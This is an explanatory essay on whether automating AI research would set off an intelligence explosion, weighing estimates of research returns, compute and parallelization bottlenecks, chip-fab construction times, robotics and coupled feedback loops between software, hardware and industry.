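The most prominent forecast based on these numbers is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Eth and Davidson. The paper forecasts how quickly progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research and nothing else got in the way. It averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

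One calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software is making AI training more efficient. After about eight and a half doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is ten times as fast as today. At that speed, what would now be a year's worth of progress would take five weeks.

The forecast is less reliable than the estimates of *r* behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, even though some of them would duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill regard values above one as unrealistic. They say the data are not enough to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between the two exponents. If both are half as large, *r* is still 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months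 instead of 17.

The equation is also least reliable at the fast rates of progress that matter most to the forecast, because economists have tested this kind of model mainly against economies growing by a few per cent a year. When progress reaches ten times today's pace, software efficiency is doubling every two weeks, and in the equation it becomes infinite about two months later.

The forecast is cautious in another respect, because it leaves out any jump in the amount of research when AI systems take over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about half a million tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems took no more computing power to run than today's.

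Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do only as much as a few thousand people. Leading AI companies already employ that many researchers, so the jump in research capacity could be small.

A fizzle can still bring rapid progress for a while. In Eth and Davidson's example with an *r* of 0.7, the software doubles in the first month after full automation, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. It improves about 30-fold in less than a year, although each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Whether breakthroughs in other fields soon follow may depend more on the size of this early burst than on whether *r* is slightly above or below one.

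### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks the whole hypothesis is unlikely. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than any person within years or months is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not provided enough evidence for it.

Thorstad begins with diminishing returns. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so the effort behind Moore's law had to grow 18-fold to keep its pace steady. A reader of the summary replied that standard growth models predict explosive growth despite steeply diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and that its output pays for more AI. The equation for software leads to a similar conclusion, because β already measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and diminishing returns stop the acceleration only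 if β is larger than λ. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad does not treat diminishing returns as decisive, and asks only for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. Estimates of *r* are the right kind of evidence, but not yet strong enough, because most of their intervals include values below one.

His next objection is that AI progress depends on many components, and any one that is hard to improve can hold back the rest. One reply is that researchers can work around a shortage of data by using more compute to generate some, and a shortage of new algorithms by training a bigger model. In a software explosion, however, both remedies would have to draw on a fixed stock of computers. Another commenter thought the same objection would have wrongly ruled out superhuman play in chess and Go. But those programs took decades to develop, during which computers became vastly more powerful.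 A bottleneck can delay progress without preventing it, and an intelligence explosion requires rapid progress.

Thorstad also points to physical and financial limits, such as the cost and energy needed to fit more transistors onto a chip. These apply mostly to hardware, but software has a limit too. There must be a best possible program for any given computer, and *r* must fall to zero as researchers approach it. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human ability, because people are presumably only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible. Training the first automated researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be a lot of waste to remove. This is a good reason to think that better software exists, but a weaker reason to think it would be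 easy to find.

The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the largest circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but the intelligence of computers did not grow by the same factor.

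Whether such gains look linear depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. More importantly, the basic software loop needs only more researchers, not more intelligent ones. But numbers may be a poor substitute for talent. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

Thorstad is more persuasive against the philosophers who argue for an explosion. David Chalmers holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more intelligent than the average person but vastly better at designing computers. Thorstad replies that the example shows the rule holding at one level of intelligence, but an explosion requires it to hold at every level along the way. Harris adds that some of Turing's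 contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design the computer.

Nick Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, but Thorstad points out that the effort was rising steeply during that time. In the equation, steady growth from constant effort would mean that β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find and any positive λ is enough for an explosion. Correcting the mistake removes Bostrom's reason for thinking an explosion almost automatic, though it does not rule one out.

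### Experiments that need more computers

The most serious bottleneck is probably compute for experiments. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it on a model. More efficient software can let the same computers run more AI researchers, but it doesn't add computers for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycles and riders. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above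 one.

In the table, a laboratory has ten computers and a growing number of researchers. The laboratory starts with ten units of research output in every case, and the formula weights computers and researchers equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 researchers | 1,000 researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | just under 20 | 20 |
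| 0.83 | 10 | 60 | 320 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 10 | about 300 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below one, even unlimited labour can speed up software progress only up to a limit, which can be low or high. For a value equivalent to the 0.83 in the table, Davidson finds in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

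Even a ceiling that high would limit software to a short period of rapid progress. Suppose β is one, close to the average in Chan and colleagues' forecast, and software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. With research at the 30-fold ceiling from the first day, software would improve 30-fold in a little over six months, compared with 22 months at today's pace. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to today's rate. It would keep slowing until researchers got more computers.

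Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They show that if it is above one, the ordinary condition applies and λ only has to exceed β. If it is below one, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

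Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their baseline model they treat this as substitution and estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when pay rises by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a company uses about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. On that estimate, artificial researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

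Their other model counts experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs, rather than units of compute. Those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If compute becomes ten times as cheap while the largest run becomes 100 times as big, each experiment costs ten times as much as before. The price of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, but the companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when nothing else can replace what they need. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

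The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The baseline model rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have changed the result very little, and it changed the result enormously. The other model has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes in advance the number of large experiments a company can run per training run, although that number is one of the inputs they are using the model to study. They warn that this second estimate could be badly wrong.

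Artificial researchers might be able to learn enough from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. They also expect better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu answer that if a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 times as many, but this gain happens only once. The condition for an explosion stays the same unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. Whitfill and Wu also argue that more efficient algorithms improve the experiments and the largest training runs equally, so the number of experiments per large training run does not change.

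Some of the most valuable ideas may also show little benefit in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes University of Chicago research which found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to discover and check. The main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues report that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found large gains from the transformer when a company trains with a lot of compute, but fairly small gains when it trains with little. Someone who had tested the transformer only with little compute might reasonably have dropped it.

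This finding also casts doubt on the estimates of *r*. They all come from years in which compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because they had more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would make less progress for the same effort. Ho and Whitfill work out one version of the correction. If the elasticity is exactly one and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, the relevant returns are a third of the original estimate. Central values of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and about 0.6, which is too low for software progress to keep accelerating on its own.

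Present evidence supports a burst of software progress after full automation much better than it supports an acceleration that continues without new chips. If a shortage of compute ended the burst, software could then improve only about as fast as companies added computers, so its later advances would come alongside those in hardware. How soon they came would depend largely on how much the improved software helped chip designers and manufacturers.

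### Work that has to happen in order

Even unlimited compute would not let researchers do everything at once, but the usual growth equation allows any rate of progress given enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and probably repeat the process several times.

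AI research also has steps that must happen in order. The calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side but do little to shorten each one. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. This should be easier for machines than for people, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessor had learned. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a million copies may produce far fewer than a million different ideas.

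Trammell concludes that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, and that better tools can raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the artificial workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion is unchanged. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, this delays the explosion but does not prevent it. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, full automation makes progress faster but does not keep accelerating it.

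In Trammell's model, an *r* below one would still rule out a software explosion, but an *r* above one would no longer guarantee it. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion. To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same small problem, such as training a simple language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Past growth rates can't show where the limit is, because no field has ever gained millions of researchers within a few months.

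Training time is the most obvious delay, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, every gain in efficiency immediately enlarges the workforce that produces the next one. If the researchers improve only when a new model finishes training, once every three months, software becomes about 18 times as efficient after 18 months, given the same exponents and starting pace. In the original forecast, it becomes about 360 times as efficient after 17 months, a level the slower loop takes about 27 months to reach.

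Companies could shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model with further training and better tools, or by giving up some capability for a shorter training run. Eth and Davidson imagine a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could use to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If companies used part of each generation's gains this way, training runs could keep getting shorter. How short they could become is uncertain, because every run has steps that must be done in order.

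## Chips, factories and automated engineering

Training a leading AI model takes months, but building a chip factory takes years. The third premise of the common-cause argument is that the machines that improve software can also do physical engineering, and the fourth is that physical work adds only short delays. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued for both in 1986. The delays he imagined were far shorter than any chip maker would promise today.

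### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about nanotechnology, Drexler distinguished AI that deals with people from "technical AI", which deals with the physical world. He expected technical AI to lead to automated engineering. This could happen without any machine passing the Turing test, because a program that designs pumps does not have to hold a conversation. He also thought brain-like electronic devices would work about a million times as fast as a brain, fast enough to do a year of design work in half a minute.

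To build the designs, Drexler proposed the assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell that would join molecules piece by piece. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote his description of a shrunken factory in which conveyor belts carry parts between tiny machines, while arms on the outside build copies of the whole. An assembler of a million atoms could have up to ten thousand moving parts.

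The speed comes from assemblers copying themselves. In Drexler's example, one assembler makes a copy in 1,000 seconds, the two make two more in the next 1,000, and so on. After ten hours, they would have doubled 36 times, to about 68 billion. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

He also expected that engineers, working from known physical laws, could finish designs for assembler-built products before anyone had built an assembler. He argued that manufacturing would then leap forward suddenly, because a stock of designs would be ready when the first assembler was built, much as a stock of idle computers would be ready for a late software breakthrough.

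The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that the leap was impossible. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom around a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, already build complicated things. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler never claimed that assemblers could build everything.

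Living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves quickly, but not how to make one that produces chips. Somebody would have to build the first assembler with ordinary tools and slow experiments, and nobody has managed it in 40 years. Drexler's argument therefore replaces the time needed to build factories with the time needed to invent the assembler, which could be longer.

### Three loops with different delays

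Recent forecasts start from the existing chip industry. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill divide AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems do all the work of improving algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, they also do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips). This improves chips without adding factories. In the chip production loop, robots do the physical work too, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows.

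| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months, to change the factories and print new chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years, to build new factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

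Forethought's researchers expect AI to automate the loops in the order shown in the table. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own employees doing it for training data. The software loop's short delay also gives companies a reason to automate it first. Chip research is harder for AI to learn because its tasks are more varied, experts pass on much of their knowledge in person, and a design or process often needs a physical test. Chip production also involves a huge range of manual jobs, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

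The percentages are the researchers' estimates of how likely it is that, once machines do all the work, doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. This is the same test as for the returns to research. For software, the researchers start from estimates by Erdil and colleagues that put *r* between 0.8 and 3.5. They adjust these to a central figure of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is why they give roughly even odds.

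For chip technology, the researchers estimate that each doubling of research and development has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled nearly 19 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The history of Moore's law therefore gives a similar ratio of about four and a half doublings of output for each doubling of effort. The researchers stop at 65 per cent partly because chip research also uses expensive equipment, which extra thinking cannot replace.

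The 80 per cent figure for chip production comes from the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output at least keeps pace with input. Any improvement in robot design then favours acceleration. Scarce minerals could offset this, although new technology has usually made up for past shortages. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the argument in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which is about why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

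These three figures rest on very different amounts of evidence. Software has many conflicting measurements, and chip technology has one long record. Chip production has no record, because robots have never built a robot factory without people. All three figures also depend on full automation having already happened, and they exclude regulation and war. The chip production loop would be the last to start and the slowest to complete a cycle, so the 80 per cent is not a forecast that chip production will soon take off.

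Each loop also has slow parts. A new chip design can sometimes go straight into an existing factory, but a better printing machine has to be built and installed first, and new materials can take much longer. Forethought's researchers doubt that the slowest parts would determine the overall speed. They think most progress comes from the quicker parts, and that the resulting AI would find ways to speed up the slower ones.

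### What AI has done for chip design

The best-known attempt to automate part of chip design has led to a long dispute. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange a chip's main blocks in under six hours, with layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used the method on several generations of its own AI chips.

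Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's method. They reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, usually did better. The Google team replied that the San Diego group had skipped the required training on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Google's main results were on its own confidential designs.

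A smaller result from 2025 is easier to accept. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs, found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers adopted the change for a future AI chip. This is a case of AI improving the hardware that AI runs on, but the change affects only a small part of one chip.

Even if AI perfectly automated chip design, new chips would still take a long time to reach mass production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* reports that, according to TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new manufacturing process, then one to two years to qualify it and reach high-volume production. If AI cut the first stage to a day, the whole cycle would be two to four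 times as fast, and further gains would have to come from faster qualification and production.

Chip manufacturing processes improve slowly. TSMC began high-volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and plans to introduce the next full step, called A14, in 2028. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei says that A14 chips will run 10 to 15 per cent faster on the same power, or use 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. AI chips improve faster because better design adds to the gains from manufacturing. Their computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

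Lithography, the printing of patterns on chips, has the longest delays. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita reported the first images made with what is now called extreme ultraviolet light in 1986, and TSMC first used it for volume production in 2019. Engineers spent those 33 years developing new light sources, mirrors and other technology. AI might have found some of the answers sooner, but people would still have had to build and test each prototype.

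### From an empty site to full output

When an analyst asked TSMC's Wei about new competitors in April 2026, he said that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. He said there were "no shortcuts," according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. TSMC has an interest in making its business sound hard to copy, but other figures are similar. Lapedus's *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?* gives a lower estimate of one and a half to two years from the start of construction to volume production.

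The time it takes to build a chip factory, or fab, depends heavily on location. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, says that getting from design and permits to first production takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. Semiconductor Digest, which reported the figures, adds that a big fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for utilities such as power, gases and water.

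TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production. The second should show how much the company has learned. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that in January 2026, after pressure from American customers, TSMC moved the start of mass production there from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that by October the company had finished the building and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

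The new date is earlier than the previous one but still later than the original target. TSMC announced in December 2022 that it had started building the second fab and would begin production there in 2026. If it keeps to its current schedule, the second fab will also have taken nearly five years, though some of that time may reflect TSMC's choices about when it wanted the capacity.

A simple example shows what such delays mean for the assumption that breakthroughs arrive together. Suppose that in January 2030 an AI system becomes able to do both AI research and chip engineering as well as the best people. Its owners immediately start to build a new fab, which takes three years, and software efficiency triples every year. When the fab opens in January 2033, software is

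3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times as efficient as at the start. If the fab needs two more years to reach full output, the figure by then is 243. With the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues used in their forecast, software would already be 256 times as efficient on opening day.

Hardware would also improve during the wait, because existing fabs would make chips with better designs. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every two years, it would be 2.8 times as high after three years. One field would still be far ahead of the other, even though the same event triggered progress in both on the same day.

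A five-year test could count this as a cluster, since the new fab opens within three years. But its opening completes only the first turn of the chip production loop. If chips from that fab help to design a better one, and that takes another three years, the second turn ends after six years at the earliest. By then software has improved 729-fold, unless it has reached its limits.

### Shorter building times and borrowed factories

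One reply is that AI would not be bound by human building schedules. Fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, which shows that some of the delay is avoidable. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock. Better planning and robots that don't tire could help with the working hours, but permits depend on officials.

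Companies also get faster at building with experience. TSMC has cut the time it needs to put up a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German report based on the Taiwanese press. These figures probably cover only part of the work, since Arizona's first fab took much longer. Davidson and Hadshar point out that ambitious companies can build complex factories in less than a year, and cite an example from outside the chip industry, Tesla's car plant in Shanghai.

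Faster construction does not help much if the equipment is late. TSMC hopes to build its later Arizona fabs in about two years each, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* notes that ASML and other toolmakers have a backlog of orders worth billions of dollars and would have to expand their own factories to deliver sooner. The delay then moves to the toolmakers, and from them to their suppliers. TSMC is due to start moving equipment into its third Arizona fab in September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, so even a company with plenty of money and urgent customers is planning more than a year ahead.

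Elon Musk's proposed chip project, Terafab, aims to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, but Observer reports that Musk himself considers the schedule highly uncertain. Success would suggest that a determined newcomer can move faster than Wei thinks, even before AI does most of the engineering.

A quicker option is to repurpose existing factories. TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and it plans to close two old factories and use the space for advanced production. An AI system with a better process could introduce it in existing factories in the same way, if it ran on much the same machines. But each converted machine stops making the older product, and only a limited number of machines are suitable.

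Converting existing factories should work better for robots than for chips. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Carmakers could therefore switch some of their factories to making robots, but not advanced chips, because car factories lack the necessary lithography machines and their rooms aren't clean enough.

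### Robots and automated laboratories

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks robots mainly lack a good controller. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but programmers had to specify every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Both uses show that machines can do skilled physical work when a competent mind controls them.

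Binder concludes from this that capable robots would arrive with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. An AI that could do every remote job would have to understand space, predict how objects move and learn as it works, which are the skills a robot needs. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

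This conclusion is less secure than the argument about hardware. A robot that drops an engine can't undo the mistake the way an AI can when designing one on a computer. Robots also need a sense of touch, and AI companies have far less touch data than text or video. Moravec placed locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last human skills that machines would match, and nothing in robotics today contradicts him.

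Cost seems less of a problem. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. If a $30,000 robot could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. No robot can yet do that in ordinary jobs. The calculation suggests that the market might grow quickly after a breakthrough in control, but it doesn't indicate how close that breakthrough is.

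The number of robots is not growing explosively. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that the most recent doubling took six years. They also estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

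Automated laboratories could speed up the research that better chips and robots require. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was reported to have made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. Many of its products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. The robots could evidently mix and heat powders without help, but identifying the products was harder.

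In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and had cut the production cost by 40 per cent. This kind of work suits automation because robots can run thousands of small reactions at the same time. There are fewer opportunities to do this when testing how a chip ages or whether a new factory runs reliably.

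### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making robots, physical production would have its own feedback loop. Davidson and Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion, in a note they describe as rough. They expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system once it has trained one, but would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the first.

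The first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe needs no new robots. AI systems would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise them as they worked, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make the average worker twice as productive and the average firm three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office staff lost their jobs and moved into manual work. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to 10. The threefold estimate for firms is doubtful because it comes from comparing average firms with the best, and some of the best firms' advantage probably lies in better equipment. But even a much smaller gain could shorten building times soon after the software breakthrough.

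In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the doubling time is based on American manufacturers, which each year produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all that output went into more factories, capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by half or more.

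The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who earn $40,000 each, because it works day and night and matches the most productive workers. It would earn back its cost in five months. Building new factories would make rapid growth more expensive and lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management would shorten it again. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively settle on about a year, though elsewhere in the note they write of "a few years".

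After that, growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Across the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Suppose the first three doublings of the number of robots take a year each, and each later set of three takes half as long as the set before. The number of robots then grows eightfold in the first three years and about 33,000-fold in just under six, by which time it doubles every 11 days. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that such learning rates should depend on the learner's intelligence, and rates from human industry may indeed be too slow for advanced AI.

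As in Ord's analysis, the final speed depends on the shortest possible generation time. The third stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion is nanotechnology of the kind Drexler imagined. They look to animals for a limit on speed, noting that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This comparison makes fast industrial doubling look easier than it is, because a fruit fly grows from food that already contains complicated molecules, while a self-copying industry has to start with ore and sand and make everything from bearings to lithography machines.

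Binder tries to include those connections by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment they use. He applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. He finds that if robots and chips replaced workers, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and would have no one to staff extra factories.

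His calculation doesn't depend on new technology, so in one way it is more cautious than Davidson and Hadshar's. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. But the figures for its 402 industries are still broad averages, and one category can include both a simple machine and one that only ASML knows how to make. If ASML's output took five years to double, the supply of advanced chips could fall behind even while total output grew quickly.

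Binder also models the transition from today's economy, which has very few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. From that starting point, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. On this timetable, engineering automation might arrive within five years of AGI.

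The test should start when AI can do software research, which could happen well before it can control robots skilfully. If AI matched the best human researchers in 2030 but robots could not do most factory work until 2036, the breakthroughs would be at least six years apart, however fast the robots multiplied afterwards.

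## How progress in one field speeds up the others

A six-year gap between automated research and automated factories is a problem for the simultaneity assumption only if each field has to make its breakthrough by itself. If better software speeds up chip design, better chips speed up software research, and both help to build factories, moderate progress in every field might be enough to make all of them accelerate.

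Computer designers in the 1980s already had this kind of mutual support, and it did not set off an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a single mathematical condition for how strong the support has to be to do so.

### A network of research fields

The model divides research into sectors, such as AI software, computing hardware and the technology used in the rest of the economy. Progress in each sector depends on how much research people and machines do there, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. An advance in one sector also makes research in the others more productive. A faster chip, for example, lets software researchers test more ideas in a week.

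In the model, AI does a share of the tasks in each sector. A column by the same four researchers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, gives the example of AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks that workers used to do in every sector, including research. A company can add to this AI labour by buying more chips.

AI workers create an economic feedback loop alongside the technological one. They raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Without AI, investment has a weaker effect because each additional machine adds less when the number of people is fixed.

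In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the long acceleration in world growth to a similar loop, in which labour could grow along with capital and technology. The loop weakened when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers would restore it, because investment could increase their number.

### When two slowing fields accelerate together

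The condition uses a matrix, *M*, which is a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which the pace of improvement in field *i* rises when the level of technology in field *j* is one per cent higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Halperin, state the result as

ρ(*M*) > 1,

where ρ(*M*) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue measures how much the whole network amplifies an improvement. If a particular mix of gains across the fields raises their pace of improvement in the same proportions, only larger or smaller, the eigenvalue is the factor between the two. Above one, growth speeds up without outside help.

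Here is an example with two fields.

| | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Pace of hardware improvement | +0.4% | +0.7% |

If hardware stands still, software that is one per cent better improves only 0.7 per cent faster, so its percentage growth rate falls. The same is true of hardware if software stands still. But if both are one per cent better, each improves 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent faster, so both percentage growth rates rise. The eigenvalues, found from (0.7 − ρ)² = 0.4², are 1.1 and 0.3, and the larger is above the threshold of 1.

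If the links are 0.2 instead of 0.4, the same calculation gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, and the acceleration disappears. Because the two fields in this example are alike, the largest eigenvalue is also the growth exponent *p*. If the first doubling takes two years, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years with the strong links, 28 with the weak ones and 60 for either field alone. The weak links therefore halve the wait but don't produce an explosion.

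For any two fields that would slow down alone, with own effects *a* and *b* and links *c* and *d*, the condition becomes

*cd* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The strengths of the two links are multiplied together, so each field has to help the other. If AI transformed factory design but better factories did nothing for AI research, the second link would be zero, and the pair could not accelerate however strong the first link was.

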